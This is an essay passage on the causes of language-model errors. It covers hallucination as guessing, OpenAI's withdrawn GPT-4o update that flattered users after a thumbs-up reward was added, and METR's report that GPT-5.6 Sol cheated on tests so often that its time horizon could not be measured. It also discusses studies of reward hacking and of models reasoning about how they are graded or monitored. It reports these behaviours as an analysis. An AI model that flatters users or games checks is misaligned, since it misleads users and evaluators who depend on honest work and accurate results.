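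In Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, Scott Alexander objects to the word "hallucination" because it makes these errors sound alien. He compares them to a student's guesses in an exam. A student who knows nothing about the cotton gin could write that Thomas Edison invented it, and naming Edison in questions about inventors would occasionally earn a point. Few students would make up a whole essay with false references, because the embarrassment would outweigh the tiny chance of a good mark. He writes that language models have no shame, so he thinks the interesting question is why they ever decline to guess, and he credits the later stages of training.

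He argues that hallucinations don't prove a model is a blind pattern-matcher, because people who understand a subject also guess. Scores rose when Kalai and colleagues stated the penalty, which supports him because it resembles how students respond when a teacher announces that wrong answers will lose marks.

Alexander is less accurate about the cause when he writes that training rewards correct guesses and doesn't punish wrong ones. A reader replied in the comments at Astral Codex Ten that next-token training does penalise a network for giving too little probability to the token that came next. For an unknown birthday, the network therefore gets a lower average loss by spreading probability over the whole year, and an invented date appears only when a program samples one. Alexander's description fits benchmarks and RLVR checks better, because they score a finished answer and usually give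 a wrong one no lower a score than a blank.

Alexander also suggests that the model knows what it is doing, because researchers have seen features related to deception become active during hallucinations. Another reader doubted this, because human brain activity can differ between true and false memories even when the person believes both. A circuit that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude supports this doubt. Claude named the wrong paper when asked for one by Andrej Karpathy, apparently because it recognised his name, which looks more like mistaken confidence than bluffing.

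### When users' ratings became a reward

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the new version flattered users and endorsed doubtful ideas. Unusually, OpenAI explained what it had changed in training. It said the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. It believed that this and other changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

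OpenAI's tests before release had mostly looked good, and users in a trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway. Controlled studies of sycophancy show that instruction tuning can already make a model agreeable. The GPT-4o episode shows that a change in the reward can make a product noticeably worse in a single update, and that measures of user approval may not reveal the problem because approval is what the training increased.

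OpenAI arrived at this explanation after the fact. It did not publish the model's checkpoints, so outside researchers could not retrain the model without the new reward and check whether the flattery disappeared.

### Passing the check without doing the task

Flattery doesn't affect a program that checks answers, but the program can have flaws. A model is reward hacking when it earns a high score without doing what the check was supposed to measure. The result may be neither typical of the training corpus nor a correct solution, in which case neither "plausible" nor "correct" describes it.

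In June, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested on its standard setup. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It gives models software tasks to estimate their 50% time horizon, which is the length of task they complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person takes. Sol's estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating attempts.

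| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The spread is so wide partly because of how METR calculates a horizon. It fits a curve in which the chance of success falls with the logarithm of the task's length $t$:

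$$P(\text{success})=\sigma(a-b\log t).$$

The horizon is the task length at which the model's success rate is 50%. Suppose a model completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 50% of 11-hour tasks, so its horizon is 11 hours. If counting some cheating attempts as successes raises the second figure to 65%, the curve flattens and the horizon rises to about 76 hours. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR's longest tasks take a person about a day, so the two larger estimates extrapolate far beyond them.

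METR doesn't regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It judged from Sol's other test results and the general trend that the model was not far more capable than its rivals. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR writes that the review didn't change its conclusions.

We can't tell from a finished model's behaviour which part of training produced it. RLVR is the obvious possible cause of gamed checks, since it reinforces any attempt that passes the check, whether or not the attempt solves the problem. OpenAI has published some evidence from its own training. In o3 and later models, reasoning about how a task might be graded or monitored became more common during reinforcement learning aimed at improving capabilities. OpenAI saw the increase in games and in tests of both ability and behaviour. Such reasoning isn't cheating, and a model could do it in order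 to follow the rules, but a model would need it to exploit a check on purpose.

METR also noted that prompts and the exact wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats. This bears on whether reward hacking is a general goal or a set of habits that appear in certain settings. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* supports the second description. The paper studied a model trained with reinforcement learning until it exploited flawed checks, and concludes that the model had learned a wide range of tricks and a slight preference for using them over honest attempts. The model sometimes ignored shortcuts that were obvious to the researchers, and its behaviour carried over only partly to tasks other than coding.

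The blogger nostalgebraist takes a similar view of the models people use. He accepts that models adapt to what a grader appears to want, but describes the behaviour users see as "context-dependent rather than universal". He reports that GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't cheat in his daily work. He thinks people would find a model close to useless if it treated every request as a test with a hidden score, because it would waste much of its effort looking for a scoring system that isn't there. He suspects that tasks resembling graded exercises bring out the cheating.

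One of nostalgebraist's critics replied that models often exploit checks in ordinary programming too, and that nostalgebraist was giving his personal experience too much weight. He found the claim about ordinary programming plausible and consistent with his argument, because some users set up work that looks much like a training exercise. Researchers could test his suggestion by giving a model the same task with and without signs that a program will score the result.

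A model can also pass a check without gaming it and still produce poor work. In an earlier comment on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, nostalgebraist praised their code as correct and reliable but complained that the models duplicated code instead of reorganising it, which makes a program harder to maintain. When he pointed this out, the models could explain exactly what was wrong. He guesses that their training exercises ended before messy code could cause problems. If so, the models learned to write code that works at the end of a session, while their knowledge of how to write maintainable code came mostly from text and had less influence on what they wrote.
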